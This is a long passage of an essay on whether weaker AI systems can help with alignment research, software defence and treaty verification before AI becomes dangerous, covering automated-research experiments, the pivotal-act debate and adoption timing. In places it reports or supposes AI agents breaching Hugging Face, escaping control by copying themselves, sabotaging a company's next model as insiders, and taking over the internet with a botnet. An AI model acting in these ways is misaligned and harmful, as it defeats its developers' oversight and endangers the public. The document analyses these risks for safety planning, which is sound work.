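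The agents did about equally well in the 30 runs where they started from a human researcher's proposal and the 30 where they chose their own direction. In both cases they had read the same survey of human research, so this doesn't mean that the agents could have managed without human ideas altogether.

The agents were more original when required to be. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The judge rated the winning methods more novel than the human ideas, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In a broader audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

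Known methods may therefore be enough for many known failures. They are less likely to be enough for failures nobody has seen before, or for those that appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes 30 minutes to test, but only a handful when each takes a week.

### Deciding what counts as success

Before Chen and colleagues' agents started, people chose what to measure. For every candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers to make sure that it tested the right behavior. The choice mattered because when agents worked on just one benchmark instead of several, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the results, acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously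 challenging".

Kirgis and colleagues left more of these decisions to their agents, which used the same model, Opus 4.8. The agents worked on two questions. The first, which is close to alignment research, was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Human researchers had already spent months on these questions and written papers about them. They rated the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

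The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early approaches, then gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector from the first few signals it tried and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

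AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders did, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They reported their negative results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed in much the same ways, but used up its model budget in about two days.

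Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, so bias among the human graders probably doesn't explain the result.

Opus 4.8 did well when people gave it a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what was worth finding out. Experiments could answer both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions, which makes the questions empirical in Carlsmith's sense. So AI has trouble with more than the conceptual part of alignment research.

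Conceptual work also carries the risk that nobody notices a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI systems that aren't scheming could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AIs detect. A solution that only looks right can be more dangerous than no solution, because the developer may go ahead and build a model it would otherwise have known not to trust.

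### What the companies' figures include

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own metrics (Fortune, 2026).

The definition allows for a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Since a plan can be short, that share is weak evidence of how much the agents influenced decisions, but OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 would be able to choose its own research questions.

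Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development also counts work done under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, which counts as leading, an AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works alone, which Claude does not yet do in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic did the rating itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work.

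The index also covers much more than alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. If safety's share of the work was similarly small, Claude could lead 26 percent of the total whether it led nearly all of the safety work or almost none of it.

Safety accounted for about 12 percent of the computing power that went to AI-driven research, twice its share of the total. This suggests that AI was driving safety research about twice as heavily as other research. But the difference may arise only because safety researchers run fewer huge training jobs, so their AI agents account for a larger share of the computing power they use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than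 safety, and proposes new measurements that companies could track.

### Experiments on small models

Once AI agents can run most experiments, safety research may be limited by computing power instead of staff. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, argues that this could shift a large share of the work to small models.

In Greenblatt's example, an experiment needs a million forward passes (each is one run of a model's calculations, enough to produce a single fragment of text). The AI doing the research needs only 1,000 passes to set the experiment up, so the experiment uses nearly all the compute. Greenblatt reasons that it would be worth using ten times as much AI labor, or 10,000 passes, to find an equally valuable experiment on a model that takes a hundredth as much compute to run. If the original experiment used a model as large as the one doing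 the research, the total compute would fall from 1,001,000 passes to the equivalent of 20,000.

This argument is about the model under study and does not imply that a weak model could do the research. Small experiments may even require a more capable researcher, who has to work out which ones would still answer the question. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, for example, Opus 4.8 studied models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Greenblatt is unsure how far researchers can shrink their experiments. Anthropic's April project is a reason for caution, since the method that worked well on tiny models did almost nothing for Sonnet 4.

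### Which abilities arrive first

Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of top-level alignment research. He points out that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, for example to make sure a more powerful successor shared its goals. So for at least some time before a loss of control, someone would probably have an AI that could serve as an alignment MVP.

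Even if Carlsmith is right, the threshold for alignment research could be very high. An AI might reach it only a few weeks before it could escape human control, and by then its developers might have little reason to trust it. Models that could patch software would have been available for years.

He could also be wrong about the order. He says "eventually", so a rogue AI could take power first and do its alignment research afterward. An AI that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself might still have the poor research judgment that Opus 4.8 showed. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the same summer that the best models Kirgis and colleagues could test failed to write an acceptable paper. That breach was far from a loss of control over civilization, but it shows that AI can be dangerous to others while still a poor independent researcher.

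Some people are more worried that AI will automate capabilities research before alignment research. Capabilities research has more tasks in which progress means improving a number, and AI does best at those. Suppose a company uses AI to automate capabilities research in January and alignment research in July, and capabilities advance four times as fast in the meantime. By July, the company would have made progress that would previously have taken two years, and its automated alignment researchers would have to start on a much more powerful system.

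Carlsmith takes some comfort that capabilities research also includes work that is hard to judge, which should slow its automation too. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to get better at judging such work. But he worries that these improvements could come too late to leave enough time for alignment. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities because useful feedback is harder to get.

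### Where a gap remains

Other safety uses of AI did not become possible much earlier than alignment research with a clear score. Claude Opus 4.6 both found serious flaws in Firefox and beat two human researchers on Anthropic's April task. The Firefox work gave Mozilla real flaws to fix, while the April method did not clearly improve Anthropic's own model. By August, Opus 4.8 had produced methods that worked on several models and tests. Any lead that defense had over this kind of alignment research was therefore probably months rather than years.

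Simpler defensive tasks may become possible even further ahead of automated alignment research. In AISLE's tests, a very small model could explain even the subtle OpenBSD flaw once someone had picked out the right function. Chen and colleagues used only Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as researchers, so their results don't show how much weaker a useful AI researcher could be.

The gap is wider for conceptual research and for experiments where the researcher has to choose the question and recognize a good answer. Models that can't yet do this work can still repair known flaws and grade transcripts for obvious lies. But they aren't capable enough for every safety use outside alignment research. For example, a model that can't tell when a research question needs a better experiment probably can't tell when a draft treaty needs a better inspection clause.

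## Whether an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to help

Someone could accept that AI can patch software and grade transcripts long before it can do conceptual alignment research, but still think these uses aren't enough to matter much. If any company eventually builds a superintelligence it can't control, patching a hospital's network probably won't save its patients. This is an objection to premise 5, that starting early matters.

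Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the objection in 2022, using the idea of a pivotal act, an action that settles the matter in humanity's favor or drastically improves the odds. The term dates from 2015 but caught on mainly after 2021, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the definition narrow so that people couldn't apply it to anything that helps a little. A paper on job losses among truck drivers, for example, wouldn't count, even if it made an AI arms race slightly less likely through economic growth and friendlier relations between countries.

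A pivotal act doesn't have to end the danger by itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI copies the brains of 50 researchers into computers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would get about 27 years of thinking time per day, which might be enough to solve alignment before anyone else built a dangerous AI.

A weak pivotal act would use an AI weak enough to be safe by default, yet strong enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky says no such act exists. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes the key passage. Its author, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, agrees with Yudkowsky on this point but not on what follows from it. Yudkowsky's usual example of a powerful enough act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks the necessary act would need only slightly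 less power. By contrast, he expected that having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on social media would do nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later.

### The dilemma

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Several developers will become able to build a catastrophic AI within a few years of one another, so it isn't enough for one of them to be careful.
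2. To change the outcome, someone must stop all the careless developers, or delay them until alignment is solved.
3. The careless developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as the careful ones. Stopping them therefore takes an AI that can find plans people couldn't have found themselves.
4. People can't fully check such plans, and an AI that can devise them could also devise ways to escape human control.
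5. An AI is therefore either too weak to change the outcome or so capable that its developers must already have aligned it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, they apply it to AI that does alignment research, persuades politicians or designs technology to stop the spread of dangerous AI. An AI designing such technology might produce blueprints for radically new machines, and people would struggle to tell whether the machines were safe to build.

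Carlsmith calls this a "no sweet spot" view, because it implies that any AI able to greatly improve society's handling of the risk could also disempower humanity.

The argument leaves out that people may need AI for jobs they know how to do but don't have enough time for. Any competent programmer can add a missing length check, but no group of people was going to search open-source software as widely as Claude models did in 2026. An AI can add a great deal of ordinary labor without producing any plan that people couldn't understand. Yudkowsky could still reply that no amount of ordinary labor will stop a determined rival.

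### An AI that only talks

Senior people in AI once suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a powerful AI with great rhetorical skill could persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. It would only have to talk, so it wouldn't need robots or a biology laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares dislike the idea of using an AI to persuade politicians on ethical grounds, and they also think it would take a dangerous AI. Politicians would be wary of an AI known for convincing anyone of anything. If one president came out of a meeting with completely different views, the next would probably refuse to go in. To succeed, the AI would have to predict many possible reactions and steer people toward a very unlikely one. An AI that could do this could also use its reasoning to escape its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the plan to training an AI to drive red cars and assuming it won't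 be able to drive blue ones.

They conclude that if good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people should present those arguments now, and that if persuading politicians takes superhuman skill, an AI with that skill is dangerous.

There is a lot of useful work between these two cases. Suppose 5,000 officials around the world each need 20 hours of patient answers, in their own language, before they understand the case for a ban. That is 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year. An AI could do much of this work even if it explained things no better than a competent civil servant. Yudkowsky and Soares report that people in Washington have repeatedly been more receptive than they expected. If so, such an AI is more likely to succeed but also less needed.

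Persuasive ability is also less closely tied to danger than the example suggests. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters in the Oxford and AISI experiments were nowhere near able to take over the world. But shifting a stranger's opinion by a few points is much easier than winning over a president who expects to be manipulated.

### An AI that only proves theorems

An AI that only writes proofs seems much safer. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI tries to prove or disprove it, and a simple program checks the result. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an extreme version, in which the program throws each proof away after checking it. The operators learn only that the statement is provable, so the AI can't use the proof to send them a message.

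Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theorem would stop the next AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future. Some people answer that a worldwide authority should ban every AI except theorem provers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work, but only because of the ban. Others trust that someone will eventually think of an important theorem, but finding it is the hard part.

The AI can't prove "I am safe to use", for example, because that isn't a mathematical statement. Anyone who could define mathematically what makes such a complicated system safe would know so much about intelligence that they could probably just design a safe AI.

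*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky telling the researcher Richard Ngo that he would be "extremely interested" in a pivotal act that needed only a theorem prover, and would put it ahead of all other research. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests having a confined, unaligned AI solve mathematical problems through interactive proofs, in which a checker asks questions that would almost certainly expose a dishonest prover. This could make the answers trustworthy, but someone would still have to find a problem whose solution mattered enough.

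AI's recent success in mathematics supports Yudkowsky and Soares here, because the results, though remarkable, don't make it harder to build a dangerous AI. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol took an hour to produce a proof of the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Ten days later, an Anthropic employee announced that the company's Fable model had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

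More modest theorems could still be useful. A company might want a proof that its file server releases a dangerous model only if two employees approve. That claim is precise enough to prove, unlike the claim that the model is safe. The proof wouldn't stop a rival from building a similar model, but it would make the existing one harder to steal.

### Many small contributions

Paul Christiano doesn't think any single theorem or act has to be decisive, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He writes that aligned AI systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy here means easy opportunities, such as poorly protected computers or ways to make money that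 nobody has taken yet. Carlsmith, who cites Christiano on this, speaks of a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

Small contributions can reduce risk a lot, even if none of them is decisive. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and each of ten contributions removes a tenth of the remaining risk, together they reduce the chance to about 17 percent (0.5 × 0.9^10).

But suppose that 40 of those 50 percentage points come from a superintelligence that could get around all ten protections. The protections then reduce only the other ten points, and the total risk falls to about 43.5 percent. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about how much of the risk such protections can't reduce.

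Christiano is writing about aligned systems in that passage, so it doesn't show that weak, unaligned ones would be useful. He argues for something closer to that elsewhere in the post. He expects AI to generate ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He adds that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field, so people could use plans they wouldn't have thought of.

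Events in 2026 partly support Christiano's view. AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in general and the search for fixes to known alignment failures, but agents were still poor at judging which questions were worth investigating. Christiano also grants that early help from AI doesn't remove the alignment problem.

Contributions from weaker AI are more useful if AI improves gradually. Christiano expects that before any AI can do something spectacular, earlier ones will have done something slightly less impressive. Defenders would then get some warning and could respond to each new ability as it appeared. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps. After one, defenders might have to face new kinds of attack using tools built for much weaker opponents.

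Carlsmith points out that the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous depends on how well the world is defended. An AI that could take over a poorly defended world might fail in a well-defended one, so defensive work by weaker systems can widen the sweet spot. But he allows that AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can do much to improve society's defenses, in which case this work would come too late.

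### Many actors instead of one

Critch thinks it is too dangerous for a single institution to try to save the world. As an alternative, he imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if many governments and companies each built and approved parts of it.

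He argues that a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. It is also more practical, because a company that planned to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into trying to act first. The company would also need employees willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might reasonably worry about what else those employees would do. In an earlier post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he argues that institutions harm themselves by believing in forcibly shutting down other projects.

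This argument is mainly about who should act, not how capable their AI must be. Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would make humanity safe, and says the idea needs many more details. Still, involving governments can reduce what the AI has to do. A government can already pass a law that lets inspectors into a data center, so it doesn't need an AI that could force its way in.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether making software unhackable even on flawed hardware would require superhuman AI. One such hardware flaw is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses part of a computer's memory so often that nearby data changes.

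A commenter with knowledge of hardware answered that Rowhammer works only if many conditions are met, including that the attacker knows the exact equipment and can run code on it. The commenter thought engineers could already make some simple devices practically unhackable, for example by making their software unchangeable and having three computers vote on every result. Another commenter objected that a system for detecting rogue AI couldn't be that simple, because it would have to process huge amounts of data and receive regular updates. Parts of Critch's immune system may therefore need no advanced AI, but the detector would have to keep up with the AIs it was looking for.

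Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it carries many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open what the defense would look like. But she still thinks the defense would require an aligned AI capable enough to run it. She also doubts that developers could build the system by dividing the work into small steps that people check one by one. Of the three, only Christiano clearly argues that AI will be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous.

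### A year of patching

Imagine a careful AI company that is 12 months ahead of a reckless rival. The rival could catch up immediately by stealing the weights of the company's best model, which are the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The company has spent the past year using older, trusted models to patch the computers that store the weights. This has cut the chance of a theft in the coming year from 60 percent to 15 percent.

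If the company needs eight months to learn how to make its next model safe, and any theft would happen early, the patching raises its chance of having enough time from 40 percent to 85 percent. That is a large benefit from an AI that couldn't have solved alignment itself. But if the company needs three years, the patching won't give it enough time, because the rival will build its own model long before then.

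Patching also doesn't protect against people and programs that already have access. A dishonest employee could copy the weights. A forum comment titled *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* points out that AI agents that write a company's code and monitor its data centers are an insider threat too. If they were misaligned, they could sabotage the company's next model without stealing anything. And if the company trains a dangerous model itself, storing it securely won't align it with its developers' intentions.

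The patches would be more valuable alongside a treaty. Suppose governments agree to stop training larger models for three years. Inspectors can look for the many thousands of chips that a training run needs, but a thief could run a stolen model on far fewer. Without good security, the most dangerous existing models could spread even if every government kept to the agreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the protection really came from the treaty, as they say it would come from the ban on everything except theorem provers. But if a theft would have made the treaty collapse, the patching was also necessary, though it could never have been enough alone.

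Yudkowsky wants to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably take decades. So on his view, a year of patching is worth little unless it helps bring about a much longer halt.

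## When plans should begin to use AI for defense and coordination

To finish a year of patching before the danger arrives, someone has to start a year ahead. A well-known 2022 plan by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts much of this work later. He imagined an AI company that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The company has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

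In Karnofsky's first phase, nobody has AI that is both transformative and safe. The company concentrates on alignment, but it also secures its computers against thieves and its own models, seeks deals with other companies to make the race less intense, and shares evidence about the risks. In the second phase, the company has a safe transformative system, but less careful developers might still release a dangerous one. The company works with governments to use its AI for defense, deterrence and hardening (making likely targets harder to attack). The third phase begins once there is little risk of anyone releasing a misaligned AI, and the bigger concern becomes people misusing obedient AI.

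If weaker models are good enough for some of the hardening, that work can move from the second phase into the first. Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla could fix them without waiting for transformative AI. Weaker models can also help with tasks already in the first phase, such as protecting the company's computers.

Deterrence and tracking a rival project whose models are as good as the company's own would mostly stay in the second phase. How capable an AI must be for these jobs depends on how capable the opposing AI is. Karnofsky expects the company to keep improving its AI during the second phase so that safe systems stay ahead of dangerous ones.

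### Getting the protection in first

Suppose that in 12 months attackers will have an AI that can take over hospital networks, and that a tool that could stop it will be ready in 14. If extra work gets the tool ready three months sooner, it will arrive a month before the danger. This is why Forethought thinks small speed-ups can matter so much. Delaying the attackers' AI by three months would also work, but usually only if several competitors agreed, whereas one team can speed up a protective tool on its own.

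Forethought suggests several ways to do this, all of which could apply to a tool for inspecting data centers under a treaty. A team could collect genuine and faked data-center records now, so that developers can train the tool as soon as a model is capable enough. It could also write a test that measures how many fakes a model detects. A good test gives developers a target and often lets them train models automatically.

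The team could then build software around the model to fetch the right records and check its answers. The next model might make this software obsolete, but Forethought thinks it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data that improves later tools. Someone also has to persuade AI companies or governments to set aside computing power for the tool, and persuade inspectors to use it.

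Forethought doesn't think anyone could make an important application available decades sooner, because companies already build what they can sell. The most profitable applications might arrive only weeks or a few months sooner, while neglected ones could arrive many months or even years sooner. This is a reason to spend charitable money on treaty tools before software defense, since several companies already sell AI that finds software flaws, but there is hardly any market for tools that check compliance with treaties before those treaties exist.

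### How long institutions take

The US government's published records of its own AI use give some idea of the adoption lag. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses that 41 agencies reported for 2025, 69 percent more than the year before. But nearly 60 percent of those with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment. The agencies compile these records themselves, and not very consistently.

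Agencies also start work on a budget 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in that time. Brookings points out that a pilot program may be obsolete before an agency can expand it.

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, attributes the gap to agencies' shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing rules, old computer systems and lack of rewards for employees who try something new. She adds that when AI improves at an increasing rate, an agency that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. Suppose an agency uses year-old models, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. When the agency's model can do one-hour tasks, the best model can do eight-hour tasks. A year later, the agency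 has the eight-hour model, but the best one can do 64-hour tasks.

Vaintrob also worries that agencies will put off adopting AI until a crisis forces them to do it quickly. They would then have less time to test it, few experts of their own, and less bargaining power with the companies selling it. The models would also be more dangerous by then. She therefore thinks starting earlier and adopting AI gradually is safer, even though early adoption has risks too.

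The time institutions have to prepare depends partly on how fast dangerous AI abilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls very quickly. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be achieved on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

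Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who develops and uses AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should therefore also reduce the harm that widely available AI can do.

Toner suggests two ways to make the buffer longer. Developers can keep a new ability private for a while before anyone releases an open version, and researchers can get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming. Much of the preparation does not need to involve AI. For example, governments could stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or plan how to restore essential services after a large cyberattack.

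For cyberattacks, the buffer may already be too short for a government. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. To finish its 18-month budget process before open-weight models gain a new ability, a federal agency would have to foresee that ability 11 to 14 months before any model had it. AI forecasters could help, although they have tended to underestimate AI progress.

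Toner limits her argument to people misusing AI. A frontier model that escaped its developer's control might leave defenders no buffer at all.

### If progress is slow

If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, or more slowly, governments could get through several budget cycles before models became much more dangerous, and defensive work done now would be useful for years.

In that case, people should already be using AI to repair known flaws, translate well-tested programs into safer languages, and grade transcripts from tests of new models. A hospital could try a patching tool on an isolated copy of its network for a few months, find out what it misses, and switch to another supplier if necessary. Companies could let AI mediate small contract disputes, where a bad compromise costs little. If governments later wanted a mediator for talks about AI, they could look at how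 well AI had handled those disputes.

Engineers should prepare inspection tools while diplomats discuss what a treaty would cover. Governments can wait for a later model before seeking recommendations on unrepeatable decisions, and use current models mainly to suggest options and point out disagreements. They have little reason to rush into wider use. Vaintrob warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to access sensitive data or influence decisions, and agencies need time to build safeguards against that.

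However, progress might speed up. An agency that had not prepared would then adopt AI in a hurry, which is what Vaintrob fears.

### If progress is fast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a much more alarming forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He worries that within six to 12 months, AI agents as misaligned as those that breached Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, an agency that started budgeting for defenses the day after he published would get the money at least six months too late.

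The defensive work to start now would then be the work people can finish in weeks. AI companies can use their models to protect their own weights. Software makers can fix their own code, as some did within weeks using Claude Opus 4.7. A hospital probably can't buy and approve an AI tool in time, but it can install the updates those software makers release, and it can turn on two-factor authentication this week.

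Governments should do as much of the slow work of adopting AI as they can before an emergency. Vaintrob proposes teams of AI experts outside government who could join an agency at short notice, and faster purchasing of systems that officials have already vetted. Outside teams and tools would still need approvals, contracts and trained staff, and arranging these during a crisis could take as long as building something new. Rival governments could also decide now which open-weight model they would accept as a mediator, and start examining it.

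Some projects should wait for better models. If the next model will arrive in three months and handle a task unaided, it makes no sense to spend six months building special software to help the current one do it. Defenders looking for subtle new flaws may also do better to arrange early access to the next frontier model than to keep searching with an old one.

Even if everyone does all this, it may not be enough. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats, economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of AI all arrive within a few years.

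### If developers slow down on purpose

Amodei wants to avoid that situation by slowing down. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also mentions more careful operations, better understanding of what happens inside models, and more testing.

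Defenders outside AI companies could also use this time. If all the leading developers slow down, attackers' models improve more slowly, so the ability defenders need rises more slowly too. Developers could study a model for a year, and it would still be close enough to the frontier to keep up with attackers. Two extra years would be enough for an agency to complete an 18-month budget process and have six months left for installation, but one extra year would be too short.

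The delays announced in 2026 were much shorter. In November, Anthropic said it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

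The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI was fully building its own successors, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's extra year or two. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models during each wait.

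A six-week delay may be long enough for Anthropic to improve its own security, but most hospitals need longer than that to sign a contract. Outsiders also can't plan around the delay because they have no way to confirm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

Tech Trenches also notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt from Anthropic's 14-day rule. A new model can therefore do defensive work two weeks before it helps with capabilities research. This gives defenders a small head start, but with the model that developers have had the least time to study.

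A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so they have "breathing room" to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down alone for a year or two, they could lose the whole lead.

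The tools for reaching and checking an agreement would therefore have to be ready before the slowdown they make possible. Governments that want this option should start testing mediators and inspection equipment now, and begin with human inspectors if the AI isn't ready. Hospitals and software makers can prepare larger projects, such as replacing old systems, and carry them out once the slowdown gives them time. The slowdown would also delay better models, so jobs that need one would have to wait longer than in the other two cases, and people would have to do the most urgent of those jobs themselves.

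### Deciding in advance when to start

Karnofsky's second phase begins when AI is both transformative and aligned, so the same starting condition applies to every use in that phase. If weaker models can handle some of these uses, it would be better to set a separate condition for each use.

Recent proposals mostly set conditions for AI developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a controlled pace of progress. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more advanced. These conditions can stop a developer from going too fast, but they don't specify when a hospital, for example, should start using AI to patch its software.

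A hospital could set its own condition for starting to use an AI security tool. It might plant 100 known flaws in a copy of its network and agree to use the tool once it finds at least 80 of them, raises no more than 50 false alarms, and repairs the flaws without breaking anything. It could also require the developer to have studied the model for six months. If the hospital negotiates the contract and trains its staff in the meantime, it can begin soon after a model passes. It should repeat the test with new kinds of flaws every few months, as attackers improve.

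### Cover and complacency

The second appendix to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research lists several practical objections to using AI for safety. One is that companies could use the idea as an excuse for dangerous work, by saying they need more powerful AI to protect everyone. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen, but replies that people should judge whether the idea is sound separately from how others might misuse it, and look for other ways to prevent the misuse.

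Anthropic's strategy shows how the two can become mixed up. Amodei wants the company to be near the front so that rivals copy its safety practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence. Amodei also argues that well-directed AI will be among the best tools for defending against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

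That may be true, but it justifies training a new model only if existing ones can't do the defensive work. Repairing flaws that an older model can find doesn't require a new frontier model. The excuse is more plausible for work with a relative threshold, such as finding flaws before an attacker with a very capable model does. A company that cites defense as a reason for its next training run should therefore be able to name the jobs its current models have failed at.

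Another objection is that people will become complacent. Carlsmith shares this concern, and says that humans will still have a lot to do and will need detailed plans for handing work over. He also worries a bit that delegating to AI could weaken human understanding and control even if the AI behaves roughly as intended. He thinks the safety benefits would probably be worth that risk, and that anyone who wants them early may have to accept some of the usual drawbacks of early adoption.

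The federal records suggest the concern is realistic. Brookings found that they lacked some required information about risk management for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed. Agencies may have safeguards they didn't document, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

A hospital could become complacent without making any obvious mistake. Suppose its AI patching tool works well for two years, so when the security engineer leaves, the hospital doesn't hire another. Then an update makes the tool miss a whole type of flaw, and nobody on the staff knows enough to notice. To guard against this, the hospital could keep an engineer who searches part of the network without AI each month and compares the results with the tool's. The hospital would give up some of the savings but learn how often the tool fails.

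Some people also fear that work on protective AI will speed up AI in general, or distract from efforts to restrain it. Carlsmith replies to the concern about speed that much of this work only uses AI once it is available, and that safety projects are small compared with what companies already spend on making AI more capable. As for distraction, he thinks using AI for safety deserves a substantial share of the effort, though he doesn't say how large. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, would presumably want more of that effort to go into the ban. Hospitals would still need protection under a ban, because existing models would remain in use.

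### Waiting for a better model

Carlsmith also lists the opposite worry, that people will start too soon. Forethought advises leaving some jobs until AI can do them cheaply. For example, a small team that began translating Bun by hand in January 2026 would have been less than halfway through when Sumner finished the job with AI in May.

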